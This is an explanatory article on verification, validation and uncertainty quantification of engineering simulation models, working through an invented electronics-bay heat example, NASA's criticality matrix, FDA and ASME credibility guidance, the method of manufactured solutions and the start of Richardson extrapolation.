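# Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification of Simulation Models

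## What verification, validation and uncertainty quantification each establish

A simulation model is a mathematical description of a real system together with the computer code that solves it. Engineers use such models to design aircraft, power plants and medical devices, and sometimes to answer questions that no test can settle. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, give examples from their work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States: the failure of a full-scale reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office block, and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Nobody will stage these events as tests, so decisions about them rely on simulation, and someone has to judge how far to trust the results.

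Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) supply evidence for that judgement. Verification checks that the equations are solved correctly. Validation checks the model against the real system. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the answer could be. A simulation's credibility is the degree to which this evidence justifies trusting its results for a stated use. The first two terms confuse newcomers because "verification" and "validation" mean the same thing in most dictionaries, as the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* points out. In simulation work they are different checks, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

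### From a real system to a number

Suppose a sealed compartment of electronics, called a bay, gives off 60 watts of heat in surroundings at 22 °C and must stay below 100 °C. The example and its figures are invented. The quantity of interest is the output on which the design decision depends, here the bay's temperature. The intended use is the full purpose of the simulation, which here is to decide whether this bay's design is acceptable at 60 W in surroundings of 22 °C.

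Schwer's *An Overview of the PTC 60 / V&V 10 Guide* illustrates the steps from a physical system to a simulation result by calculating how far an aircraft wing's tip bends under a given load. The analyst first chooses a conceptual model, a set of assumptions about what matters physically. Here the wing is treated as a laminated composite beam, rigidly fixed at one end, with the load spread evenly along it. The mathematical model turns those assumptions into equations, in this case a standard theory of slender beams plus the conditions at the fixed root and the free tip. The computational model then divides the beam into small pieces so that a computer can solve an approximate version of the equations and calculate the deflection.

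For the bay, the conceptual model holds that all the electrical power becomes heat, that all the heat flows out to the surroundings, that the temperatures have settled, and that the heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference driving it. The mathematical model is one line:

T = T_s + P × R

Here T is the bay's temperature, T_s the temperature of the surroundings, P the power, and R the thermal resistance, which is the number of degrees the bay warms per watt. The resistance depends on the bay's shape and materials. A code computes it by dividing the structure into small cells and solving the heat-flow equations across them, which gives 1.12 °C per watt. The bay therefore warms by 60 × 1.12 = 67.2 °C, to 89.2 °C.

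That leaves a margin of 10.8 °C, which looks comfortable, but engineers have run only one physical test, at 50 W on a bench prototype.

### Where the number can go wrong

Errors enter at every step and have different remedies. Model-form error comes from the assumptions and equations, and it would remain even if a computer solved the equations exactly with the right inputs. The bay's equation treats the resistance as a constant, but a real bay also loses heat by radiation and moving air, and neither loss grows in strict proportion to the temperature difference. Schwer's wing has a similar weakness at its root, where the equation assumes a perfectly rigid clamp that no laboratory can build.

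Numerical error comes from the code. A computer replaces smooth curves with finite steps, rounds its arithmetic, and stops iterating when an answer appears to have settled. Programming mistakes also count as numerical error. Input error comes from giving the model wrong values. If the surroundings are at 30 °C instead of 22 °C, the same equation gives 97.2 °C. If the true resistance is 1.30 °C per watt, about 16 per cent above the computed value, the margin disappears.

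Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, sets out how a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) does the accounting. Write S for the simulated value and T for the true value, here of any quantity of interest. Then

S − T = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input

where the terms on the right are the model-form, numerical and input errors. Nobody can observe T directly. What engineers have is a measurement D, which carries an error δ_D of its own, so the gap they see between simulation and experiment is

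E = S − D = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

Rearranging gives the quantity that validation is after:

δ_model = E − δ_num − δ_input + δ_D

So engineers estimate the error in the equations by subtraction instead of measuring it directly, and any mistake in estimating the other terms carries over into the result.

The line between input error and model-form error is also partly a matter of choice. An engineer may treat particular input values as part of the model under test, so that errors in them count as model error, and Freitas insists that anyone reporting the result make clear which convention applies. For the bay, error in the casing's heat conductivity could be counted as either. The choice would not change the total error, but it would change the explanation of that error and the advice on how to reduce it.

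### What each activity does

Verification has two parts, code verification and solution verification. Code verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly by running it on problems with known answers. The bay's code could, for example, compute the resistance of a plain flat wall, which can be worked out by hand. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, where the exact answer is unknown. For the bay, that means repeating the calculation with smaller cells and checking whether the result of 1.12 changes. This is needed even when the code is correct because, as Schwer notes, software developers can check their algorithms but cannot guarantee that a customer has chosen a fine enough mesh (the pattern of cells).

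Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real system for its intended use by comparing it with a referent. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) allows the referent to be the real system, a similar system, established theory or even a more detailed simulation. The less the referent resembles the real system, the more the engineer has to justify the comparison. The bay's referent is a bench prototype tested under a single condition, so the model's domain of validation, the range of conditions over which it has been shown to agree with its referent, cannot yet extend beyond that condition.

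The intended use also determines how close the agreement must be. An error of 3 °C is acceptable when the margin is 10.8 °C but not when it is 2 °C. Simulation engineers therefore treat validation as measuring the degree of agreement. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues) contrasts this with software and systems engineering, where verification checks that a product meets its specification, validation checks that it serves its purpose, and the outcome is a yes or a no. This difference causes much confusion in mixed teams, because a software tester who reports that the bay's code is "validated" may mean only that the program does what its users asked for.

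Uncertainty quantification expresses the remaining doubt as a statement about the values the real quantity may take. In a 2012 report, a committee of the US National Academies accepts a bounding interval, a confidence interval or a probability distribution as the form of this statement. The statement should combine the effects of uncertain inputs, numerical error, model-form error and real variation between units.

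That last item, aleatory uncertainty, differs from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The committee illustrates the difference with a weapons stockpile. Suppose manufacturing faults spoil one weapon in ten at random. Alternatively, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, in which case none of the weapons will work. Each weapon has a 0.1 chance of failure in both cases, so that figure alone does not distinguish them. But an owner of a thousand weapons can plan around about a hundred duds, and cannot plan around a one-in-ten chance that none will work.

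Calibration, a legitimate but separate activity, means adjusting a model's parameters until the model agrees with data. The National Academies committee shows how it fits with the other activities in a simple example. The aim is to predict how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, using a tower only 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so the fall time from height h is √(2h/g). The committee assumes only that g lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, which puts the 100-metre fall time between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. It calibrates the model by using timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres to narrow the range of g. It then validates the fitted model against the 60-metre drop, which it left out of the fitting, and the prediction agrees. Predicting the 100-metre fall still requires extrapolating beyond the tests, and the committee admits that confidence in this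 extrapolation is hard to quantify formally.

### Why one check cannot stand in for another

Verification is mathematical. It establishes how accurately a program solves its equations, whether or not those equations describe anything real. An engineer could verify the bay's code to ten decimal places without learning whether real bays have a constant thermal resistance.

Agreement with an experiment is an equally weak guide to whether the code is correct, because errors can cancel, as Oberkampf and Trucano warn. For example, a coarse mesh might make the computed temperature at 50 W 5 °C too low, while the equations, which ignore radiation, make it 5 °C too high. The simulation then matches the measurement, but refining the mesh until the numerical error disappears leaves the result 5 °C too high. Even on the coarse mesh, the two errors might not cancel at 60 W. Schwer's committee therefore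 made it a principle that verification must come before validation.

Calibration is the easiest of these activities to mistake for success. The bay's equation has one adjustable number, R, and some value of R will reproduce whatever temperature the single test at 50 W gives. A reading of 80 °C requires 1.16 °C per watt, and a reading of 90 °C requires 1.36. The model would agree with either reading, so the agreement is no evidence that the equation is right. New data help only if they are independent of the calibration data. In the tower example, a stopwatch that runs 2 per cent fast would lengthen every reading by 2 per cent. Calibration would then give a value of g about 4 per cent too small, and the model would still match the 60-metre drop timed on the same watch.

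Schwer proposes calibrating on one experiment and validating on another. If the assumption of a rigidly fixed wing root proves too crude, the analyst builds a laboratory copy of the joint between wing and fuselage, measures its stiffness, puts that value into the wing model, and only then compares the model with the wing test again.

A careful uncertainty range can also mislead if the model is wrong. Suppose the engineer trusts the resistance to within 5 per cent. The bay's temperature then lies between 85.8 and 92.6 °C, safely below the limit, provided the equation holds. If it does not, the true temperature may be well outside that range, and further sampling of R will not reveal the error. A model that predicts one output well may also predict another poorly. The National Academies committee notes that predictions of the maximum stress in a component may be far more uncertain than predictions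 of the average stress. Similarly, a bay model that gets the average air temperature right may miss a hot spot on one chip.

Each check depends on the ones before it. Weak code verification undermines solution verification, and weakness in either undermines validation, because analysts can't then tell an error in the equations from an error in solving them. Good results in a later check do not make up for weakness in an earlier one.

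The founding documents differ on how much a successful validation permits. Schwer writes that a model which passes the tests in its validation plan can make the desired predictions "with confidence", including predictions beyond the experimental data. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) describes the results of verification and validation as historical statements, reproducible evidence of the accuracy a model has reached on specified problems, and adds that they make no direct claim about the accuracy of predictions. The AIAA wording is safer. Schwer's holds only if the chosen tests resemble the intended use closely enough, which is a judgement about physics that the tests cannot settle, and Schwer himself lists confidence beyond the range of the experiments among the unsolved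 problems. For the bay, a good result at 50 W on the bench would be evidence of accuracy only under those conditions, and relying on the model at 60 W in service would take a further argument.

### How the standards came about

Operations researchers, who modelled factories, economies and wars, were the first to argue over these terms, in the 1960s and 1970s. Oberkampf and Trucano judge that most of their models could not be validated in any meaningful way. After six years of committee debate, the AIAA published a guide in 1998 that gave fluid-flow simulation a common vocabulary, borrowed largely from the US Department of Defense. An ASME committee for solid mechanics, chartered in 2001, approved its guide in 2006. A second ASME committee, for fluid flow and heat transfer, first met in 2004 and issued a standard in 2009. NASA published its standard in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle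 Columbia. Blattnig and colleagues report that when NASA surveyed the field, the existing guides contained no requirements and no US federal agency had a simulation standard. NASA revised its standard in 2016 and again, substantially, in March 2024. By March 2026 ASME offered eleven documents, covering terminology, solids, fluids, nuclear systems, medical devices, manufacturing and the choice of software. None of them deals specifically with simulators that learn their behaviour from data, although Dowding, in *Overview of ASME V&V20-2009*, lists machine learning among the areas where ASME is developing standards.

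## Stating the decision and how much evidence it needs

Before the bay's engineers check any code or compare anything with an experiment, they have to write down the intended use, the quantity of interest and the evidence that would satisfy them. How demanding they should be depends on what happens if the simulation is wrong and on what other evidence they have.

### Writing down the use

NASA requires a written record of a model's intended use. The record covers the parts of the real system the model includes, the results engineers expect from it, the conditions over which they plan to validate it and the decision it will inform. In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) places this record in the first phase of a model's life, before anyone chooses a modelling concept, and follows it with an assessment of how critical the decision is.

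Pathmanathan (2024), a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises that the question should concern the real world, not the model, and should not be too broad. His slides present the FDA's guidance on simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence about medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), and share its title. He gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a bad question. "Is the bay model accurate?" would also be bad, because nobody can act on the answer. "Will the bay stay below 100 °C while it gives off 60 watts in surroundings at 22 °C?" is better, because one computed temperature answers it. This question also states the surrounding temperature, so it does not cover warmer surroundings, and anyone who later moves the bay into a hot cabinet needs a new statement.

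Acceptance criteria come next. NASA requires a record of them for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity (how strongly the answer responds to each input), along with minimum levels on the 0-to-4 credibility scale that a later section explains. For the bay, the team might write the following, with invented figures:

| Check | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Verification | The numerical error in the computed temperature is at most 1 °C |
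| Validation | The computed and measured temperatures at 50 W differ by at most 3 °C |
| Uncertainty | The upper end of the 95 per cent range for the temperature at 60 W is below 100 °C |
| Sensitivity | The team has varied each input over its plausible range and listed those that move the answer by more than 2 °C |

The 3 °C comes from the margin. At 50 W, in surroundings at 22 °C, the model predicts 22 + 50 × 1.12 = 78 °C. If the real bay runs 3 °C hotter than that, and the gap grows in proportion to the power, then at 60 W the gap would be 3.6 °C and the real temperature would be 92.8 °C instead of the computed 89.2 °C. That leaves 7.2 °C of the margin to cover numerical error, uncertain inputs and anything a bench test cannot detect.

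### Why the criteria have to come first

The bay's team is a little late, since it already knows the computed answer. But nobody has compared the model with the bench reading yet, so the team can still set a validation criterion without knowing whether the model will meet it.

Suppose instead that the engineers see the measurement before setting a criterion, and that the bench thermometer reads 84 °C. The model is 6 °C too low and would fail the 3 °C criterion. Someone then suggests that agreement within 10 per cent is reasonable for a thermal model. The measured rise above the surroundings is 62 °C and the computed rise is 56 °C, a shortfall of 9.7 per cent, so the model passes. Nobody has lied, and 10 per cent is a common tolerance. But a rise of 62 °C at 50 W means a resistance of 1.24 °C per watt, which would take the bay to 96.4 °C at 60 W. That leaves a margin of 3.6 °C instead of the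 computed 10.8 °C, yet the engineers report the model as validated.

A team can do this by moving the tolerance, or by choosing after the test which measurement counts. Suppose a prototype has ten thermometers, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of agreeing with a wrong model by luck. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Engineers who decide afterwards which sensor best represents "the bay's temperature" can therefore find support for a wrong model more often than not. The same thing happens when they look for a faulty sensor only after a disagreement.

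The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), which covers simulations of drugs, has the most explicit rule on timing. Under this guidance, to "pre-define" an analysis means to document it before accessing the data or performing the analysis, and developers' reports must include a justification for any later change. NASA's requirement to record acceptance criteria does not state a deadline, though the handbook has an appendix on when to meet each requirement.

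A simulation that misses a criterion may still be usable. NASA requires an explicit warning to the decision-maker when a criterion is missed or evidence is absent, with at least a qualitative estimate of the effect on the results. Pathmanathan likewise tells manufacturers who miss a goal to consider whether they can explain why the results are still adequate. That seems right, because criteria written early can turn out to be badly chosen. A numerical error of 1.2 °C against a limit of 1 °C should not be enough to reject the bay. If the limit was written down beforehand, though, the decision-maker can see that the team is asking for an exception.

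### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA offers a grid that combines two ratings to determine how strict to be. One rating, consequence, measures the harm that could follow if the decision turns out badly, on five levels. Negligible covers effects that do not matter, and minor covers first aid and small repairs. Moderate means a minor injury, equipment out of service until repaired, or a mission that misses a few of its success criteria. Significant means severe injury or major damage, and catastrophic means death, permanent disability or total loss.

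Influence is the weight of the simulation among all the evidence for the decision:

- At level 5, controlling, the simulation is the only evidence.
- At level 4, significant, the evidence comes mainly from the simulation, with support from another credible model or from tests on a similar system.
- At level 3, moderate, the simulation and the other evidence are in balance.
- At level 2, minor, the decision rests on other evidence and the simulation gives limited support.
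- At level 1, negligible, observations of the real system carry the decision and the simulation adds very little.

The two ratings together give a colour:

| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
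| 2 Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in the six red cells are clear candidates for meeting every requirement of the standard. In the nine yellow cells, project management decides how much of the standard to apply, together with the delegated Technical Authority, the official who approves departures from it. In the ten green cells, the decision does not require the standard to be used. If the consequence is negligible, a project may rely on a simulation alone and the cell is still green. If the consequence is catastrophic, no cell is green, however much other evidence there is. This also applies to simulators that judge plans made by AI systems, which are discussed later.

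Suppose that overheating in the bay would shut the electronics down and put the equipment out of service until someone repaired it, without hurting anyone. The consequence is then moderate. The evidence is mostly the simulation, with some support from the bench prototype, so the simulation's influence is significant and the cell is yellow. Without the bench test, the simulation would be the only evidence, so its influence would be controlling and the cell would be red. If the same bay held a computer whose failure could kill a crew, the cell would be red with or without the test. The equations, the code and the computed 89.2 °C are identical in all of these cases, but the decision and the other evidence for it differ, so a single criticality rating for the model can't cover every job.

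From top to bottom, the colours in the moderate column are red, yellow, yellow, green and green. The bay's team can do little to reduce the consequence of overheating without changing the design, but it can reduce the simulation's influence by gathering other evidence. To reach green, it would need at least some test data from a real bay in its real surroundings.

### The risk-informed method for medical devices

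ASME's V&V 40 standard for medical devices, still in its 2018 edition, also matches the credibility a model needs to how heavily the decision relies on it and what would follow if the decision were wrong. Pathmanathan explains the standard's terms. The manufacturer first states the question of interest, the real-world question it wants to answer. It then states the context of use, which covers the model's role and scope in answering that question and any bench, animal or clinical evidence used alongside it. Next it assesses the model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.

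The manufacturer then divides the evidence into factors, lists possible levels of rigour for each, and chooses a credibility goal for each factor according to the model risk. NASA's matrix instead produces one colour for the whole effort. For the number of samples in a bench test, Pathmanathan gives three levels: a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. The bay's one prototype would be at the lowest level, which might be good enough for a low-risk use but would be hard to defend for an implant.

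The FDA's 2023 guidance turns this into nine steps. Three define the use and the risk, three plan the evidence and argue in advance that it will be enough, and three carry out the work, judge the result and report it. The guidance also accepts more kinds of evidence than ASME's method, which implicitly assumes that the manufacturer will validate against new, well-controlled bench tests. Such tests are often impossible for a model of a living patient. The FDA recognises eight kinds, including tests in living bodies, comparisons with population data, and arguments that the model's assumptions are plausible. The manufacturer should still cover code verification and numerical error, and show in some way that the model can reproduce real behaviour.

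In 2026, ASME published a full worked example on the tibial tray, the part of a knee replacement that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in a range of sizes, and manufacturers test them for fatigue by loading them repeatedly in a laboratory rig. In the example, a computer model of that test identifies the worst-case size for the laboratory to test.

The physical test that follows cannot correct a wrong choice of size. If the model picks the wrong tray and that tray passes, a weaker one reaches patients untested. The simulation may be nearly the only evidence of which size is weakest. The context of use therefore has to describe exactly what the model decides, because "simulation supported by physical testing" would make the risk sound smaller than it is.

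In April 2026 the FDA still listed the 2023 document as its final guidance for devices. It applies to models built from physics or known mechanisms, but not to standalone statistical and machine-learning models. The FDA's newer documents concern drugs. A January 2025 draft on AI models also starts with the question of interest, context of use and model risk. The guidance on drug simulations, issued in June 2026, adapts concepts from ASME's standard 40 and does include machine learning. Under it, developers rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high. When influence and consequence differ, whichever matters more may determine the risk rating, and the developer has to explain the choice. NASA's grid marks a moderate consequence red when the simulation is the sole evidence, whereas a drug developer in the same position could argue for a medium or high risk rating.

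### How a project can shade its own rating

All of these ratings are judgements, usually made by people with a schedule to meet. A project that rates its simulation yellow instead of red gains discretion over how much of the standard to follow. NASA also uses the criticality assessment to decide which models are subject to the standard.

The definitions leave much to judgment. NASA lets each project decide what "few", "many" and "most" mean in the consequence table. In its illustrative cost levels, the boundary between moderate and significant consequences is 10 per cent of the programme's budget. When the model's influence is significant, an estimated loss of 9 per cent is therefore yellow and one of 11 per cent is red. Projects may adjust the matrix or use another method, provided they record which one they used. They also set their own minimum credibility levels, since NASA requires them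 only to determine and report the levels they reach. For medical devices, ASME relies on "sound engineering judgment", and Pathmanathan says the FDA's guidance does not cover the specific level of credibility a submission needs.

The bay shows how small a push can change the rating. NASA's short description of significant influence requires support from a similar system, which the bench prototype arguably provides. The detailed table requires ample test data on similar systems or credible results from another model, and one reading at 50 W is not ample. But controlling influence means having no such information at all, so the bay fits neither row. An engineer who wants a yellow rating can cite the short description in good faith.

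The standards address this mainly by making the judgement visible and giving someone else a chance to challenge it. NASA requires the criticality rating to be recorded and included among the risks that engineers assess and report to decision-makers. The Technical Authority helps set the consequence thresholds and decide which models the standard covers. One weakness is that NASA's list of outcomes that the Technical Authority has a particular duty to assure includes the intended use and the acceptance criteria but not the criticality rating.

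The FDA's arrangement is stronger because the reviewer works for a different organisation and can read the justification before the results exist, then object while the manufacturer still has time to run another test. Pathmanathan recommends that manufacturers present their plan to the agency before the study. In the drug guidance, the FDA expects a written justification for every low, medium or high rating, at both planning and submission. The ratings are still not objective, and both FDA documents are non-binding recommendations.

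A project without an outside reviewer can still check how easily its rating would change by moving each judgement one step in the unfavourable direction. Four of NASA's nine yellow cells border a red one, and the bay is in one of those four. Raising the simulation's influence to controlling or the consequence to significant would make it red. The team would do well to treat it as red and apply the whole standard. Alternatively, it could run a proper series of bench tests and build a second, independent model. If both proved sound, the simulation's influence would fall to moderate, and the bay would stay yellow even if either rating were one step too low.

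## Checking the code and the numerical error

The bay's team allowed a numerical error of at most 1 °C in the computed temperature. To show that the error is within this limit, the team must verify the code before estimating the error in this particular run, because the usual estimates of mesh error assume that the answer approaches the right value as the cells shrink. If a programming mistake makes the answer converge smoothly to a wrong value, the estimate will still be small.

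### How fast the error should shrink

The rate at which the mesh error should shrink follows from the approximation that the code uses. A simple example is the equation

−u″ = f, for x between 0 and 1

which gives the steady temperature u across a wall one unit thick. The wall has a conductivity of 1, a heat source of strength f warms it from inside, and both faces stay at zero. The second derivative, u″, measures how sharply the temperature profile curves. The central-difference method estimates it from three neighbouring points a distance h apart:

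u″(x) ≈ [u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h²

To find the error in this estimate, write u(x − h) and u(x + h) as Taylor series, which express a function's nearby values through its derivatives at x. Adding the two series cancels the odd derivatives and leaves

[u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h² = u″(x) + (h²/12) u⁗(x) + terms in h⁴ and higher

where u⁗ is the fourth derivative. For small h the error is proportional to h², so halving the spacing should divide it by four. When a method's error falls in proportion to h^p, p is its order of accuracy. The formal order is the one that the algebra predicts, here 2. The observed order is the one that a tester measures from the program's output. A tester who knows the exact answer needs only two meshes. If the error is E₁ on the fine mesh and E₂ on the coarse one, and r is the ratio of their spacings, then

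p = ln(E₂ / E₁) / ln r

Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four tests of a code from least to most rigorous: judging whether the output looks right to an expert, measuring the error against a known answer, checking that the error shrinks as the grid is refined, and checking that it shrinks at the formal rate. Roy recommends the last test for accepting a code because it is the hardest to pass and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes.

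### Manufacturing a problem with a known answer

The test needs an exact answer, and few realistic equations have one. A plain flat wall with no heat source does, but it makes a poor test. The temperature varies linearly from one face to the other, so the fourth derivative is zero and central differences are exact on any mesh, leaving no error from which to measure the order of accuracy. The temperatures also do not depend on the conductivity, so a code with the wrong conductivity would get all of them right, and only the computed resistance would reveal the mistake. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, complains that vendors of early fluid-flow codes similarly made misleading accuracy claims based on textbook flows in which some terms in the equations played no part.

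The method of manufactured solutions avoids the shortage of exact answers by working backwards. The tester chooses an answer and then finds the problem that it solves. For the wall, the steps are:

1. Write down the equation, −u″ = f.
2. Choose a solution. Here u = sin(πx), which is smooth, curved, and zero at both faces.
3. Put the solution into the equation to find the heat source that would produce it. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so f = π² sin(πx).
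4. Run the code with this f, and with both faces at zero, on several meshes.
5. Compare the output with sin(πx) at every point and record the largest error.
6. Calculate the observed order and compare it with the formal order.

With spacings of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, the largest errors are 0.0083, 0.0021 and 0.0005. Each halving of the spacing divides the error by about four, so the observed order is 2 and the code passes.

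The code receives only the heat source and the face temperatures and has to compute the sine curve from them, so the procedure is not circular. Roache admits that it sounds circular and says that this made engineers slow to accept it.

The advantage is greater when the equation is hard. Suppose that the wall's conductivity rises with temperature, so that the equation becomes −[(1 + βu)u′]′ = f, where β is a constant. Solving this for a given f takes some work, but finding the f that goes with u = sin(πx) takes only differentiation:

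f = π² sin(πx) [1 + β sin(πx)] − βπ² cos²(πx)

For longer equations, testers use software to do the differentiation. *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)*, a documentation page for Idaho National Laboratory's simulation framework MOOSE, demonstrates a tool that derives the source term from an equation and a chosen solution and prints it in a form the simulation can use.

The chosen solution need not be physically realistic. Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012), in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes*, illustrate the method with a bar whose temperature grows exponentially for ever. No real bar does this, but the test only requires an exact solution of the modified equation, and the source term makes it one. Realistic solutions can even cause problems. Veluri and colleagues describe another group's work in which solutions resembling real turbulent flow often led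 to unstable calculations or to errors that did not shrink.

The solution should exercise every term in the equations. A sum of separate functions of x and y, for example, has a cross-derivative of zero, so a mistake in a cross-derivative term would go unnoticed. The terms should also be of similar size, or a large one can hide an error in a small one. Veluri and colleagues therefore set the viscosity artificially high in one of their tests, so that friction contributed about as much as the other terms.

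### A mistake that leaves the plot looking right

Now suppose that a programmer has typed the conductivity as 1.05 instead of 1. The tester derives f from the correct value, as before, and runs the same three meshes:

| Spacing h | Largest error, correct code | Largest error, conductivity 5 per cent too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0083 | 0.040 |
| 1/20 | 0.0021 | 0.046 |
| 1/40 | 0.0005 | 0.047 |

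On a plot, the faulty result is a smooth, symmetrical hump that starts and ends at zero, as it should. Its peak is about 0.95 instead of 1, which few people would notice without the exact curve beside it. But as the mesh is refined, the error settles near 0.048, the difference between 1 and 1/1.05, instead of approaching zero, so the observed order of accuracy is about zero.

The coarsest of the three meshes gives the smallest total error because its mesh error makes the peak about 0.008 too high, which cancels part of the shortfall from the wrong conductivity. A team that tested only on that mesh, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, would accept the code.

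The tester has to derive the source term independently of the code. If the tester calculated f with the program's conductivity of 1.05, the manufactured problem would contain the same mistake as the code, and the errors would shrink at second order as if the code were correct. Even a carefully derived source term can be entered into the program incorrectly. Roache describes a 2007 study by Bond and colleagues in which the software that generated the source terms wrote constants with too few digits, which corrupted the first round of tests.

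### Mistakes in working codes

*Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Pautz, 2001) applies the method to Attila, a Los Alamos code that calculates how radiation travels through matter. Some of the test problems were so simple that the code should have reproduced the chosen solution exactly, apart from rounding. It did not, and Pautz traced the failures to mistakes in the routines that read the input, a division by zero for certain material properties, and wrong handling of some boundary data. After he corrected these, Attila gave the exact results.

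Pautz's tests also showed that he and his colleagues had been wrong to think all the code's results converged at third order. Only averages over the whole problem did, while local values converged at second order. Their earlier analysis had covered only one spatial dimension. An unexpected order may therefore come from a programming mistake or a gap in the theory, and a tester needs to do the mathematics as well as the runs to tell which. Roache would still accept such a code as verified at the observed order.

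The observed order rarely equals the formal order exactly, so testers also have to decide how large a difference to accept. Wu and Mitchell point out that even the most rigorous tests of numerical software often rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds.

### Salari and Knupp's blind test

Pautz was looking for mistakes in a code that he could examine and correct as he went. Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, ran a harder trial at Sandia. Knupp altered a fluid-flow code that Salari had written and verified, without telling Salari what he had changed, and Salari tested each altered version with manufactured solutions. Roache, who summarises the results, stresses that this was a full code with many options.

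In one of the 21 cases, a placebo, Knupp had changed nothing. In several others the fault lay outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results after the run. Salari detected the mistakes in all ten cases where they would affect the accuracy of the solution, along with several less serious mistakes. Salari did not detect a number of what Roache calls formal mistakes, which do not change the order of convergence, and Roache says the theory predicts this.

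Ten out of ten is a strong result, but one colleague chose the mistakes and the code's own author looked for them, so the trial says little about how a less skilled tester would do. It also leaves out several kinds of mistake that the method cannot detect:

- **Speed and robustness.** If a mistake makes the equation solver take ten times as many steps to reach the same answer, or makes the program crash on difficult problems, the errors on the successful runs still shrink at the right rate.
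- **Options that the test did not use.** A manufactured solution for heat conduction gives no information about the radiation routine. Each choice of physical model or boundary condition that changes the equations needs its own test.
- **Approximations that do not depend on the mesh.** The bay's model might include only 20 centimetres of the surrounding air. If that is too little, refining the mesh will not help, and the team has to move the boundary outwards and see whether the temperature changes.

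The main practical objection to manufactured solutions is the number of options to test. William Rider, another verification specialist, told Roache that the method puts a large burden on development teams because the source terms are difficult to write and prone to error. Roache accepts this but argues that traditional testing is a greater burden. If a code has 100 combinations of options that testers cannot separate, and each needs ten simple textbook problems, they must run 1,000 mesh refinement studies. With one manufactured solution for each combination, they run 100. This comparison assumes that developers intend to test every combination, and it seems that many do not. Roache advises users not to assume that a commercial, open-source or government code is verified. The bay's engineers therefore need to ask their vendor for evidence that covers the options they use, or run the tests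 themselves. Many commercial codes make this possible because they already accept a heat source that varies from place to place.

### Why agreement between two codes is weak evidence

It is much easier to run the same problem on a second code and compare the answers. If they disagree, at least one of the codes must be wrong or solving a different problem. *HOW4 Verification* (Galbraith and Olliver Gooch, 2016) reports that three groups in a 2016 workshop on fluid-flow codes withdrew their results after concluding that their codes contained bugs. Other groups changed how they calculated forces or treated boundaries. The most common mistake was to let viscosity vary with temperature when the problem called for a constant.

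Agreement between two codes is much less informative. Suppose that two teams write separate codes for the wall and both take the conductivity of 1.05 from the same faulty data sheet. With a spacing of 1/20, both get a peak of 0.954 and agree to every digit, although the right answer is 1. Less obvious kinds of shared error are more likely in practice. Roy warns that developers often base new codes on earlier algorithms and carry over their errors, and that comparing a code with an unverified one cannot verify either. The *Introduction* to Nalu, an open-source flow code, says that code-to-code comparison is not rigorous because the other code's solution contains its own errors from its mesh and iterations.

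Programming mistakes also make results hard to reproduce. If developers validate a model with a faulty code, the data agree with the model plus the mistake, and another team that programs the same model correctly will get different results. Roache says this has happened in fluid dynamics, where codes that supposedly contained the same turbulence model gave different answers, partly because of coding errors and partly because the published descriptions were incomplete.

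### Numerical error in a single run

Nobody knows the exact answer for the bay, so the team has to estimate the error from the calculations. Apart from mistakes in the input files, the error comes from rounding, incomplete iteration and the mesh.

Rounding error is usually tiny, but *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* explains that on extremely fine meshes it can accumulate until it exceeds the mesh error. Refining the mesh further then makes the answer worse.

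Iteration error can be large even when the answer changes little from one step to the next. Suppose the bay's temperature changes by 0.01 °C in the latest step, and each later change is 99 per cent of the one before. The remaining changes add up to 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 0.99 °C, almost all of the 1 °C that the team allowed for numerical error. Roy recommends putting the current answer back into the equations and measuring how far they are from balancing. Users should not trust the default settings in commercial flow codes, which Roache says often stop the iterations far too early.

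Roy recommends that rounding and iteration errors be at least 100 times smaller than the mesh error before testers calculate an order of accuracy. The calculation relies on small differences between runs, which these errors can easily obscure.

### Richardson extrapolation

The mesh usually causes the largest of the three errors, and engineers estimate this error by solving the same problem on several meshes. Lewis Fry Richardson used the idea to improve his hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam.

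Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the answers on a fine, a medium and a coarse mesh with spacings h, rh and r²h, and let F be the unknown answer on an infinitely fine mesh. If the cells are small enough for the leading error term to dominate, then

f₁ = F + g h^p

f₂ = F + g (rh)^p

f₃ = F + g (r²h)^p

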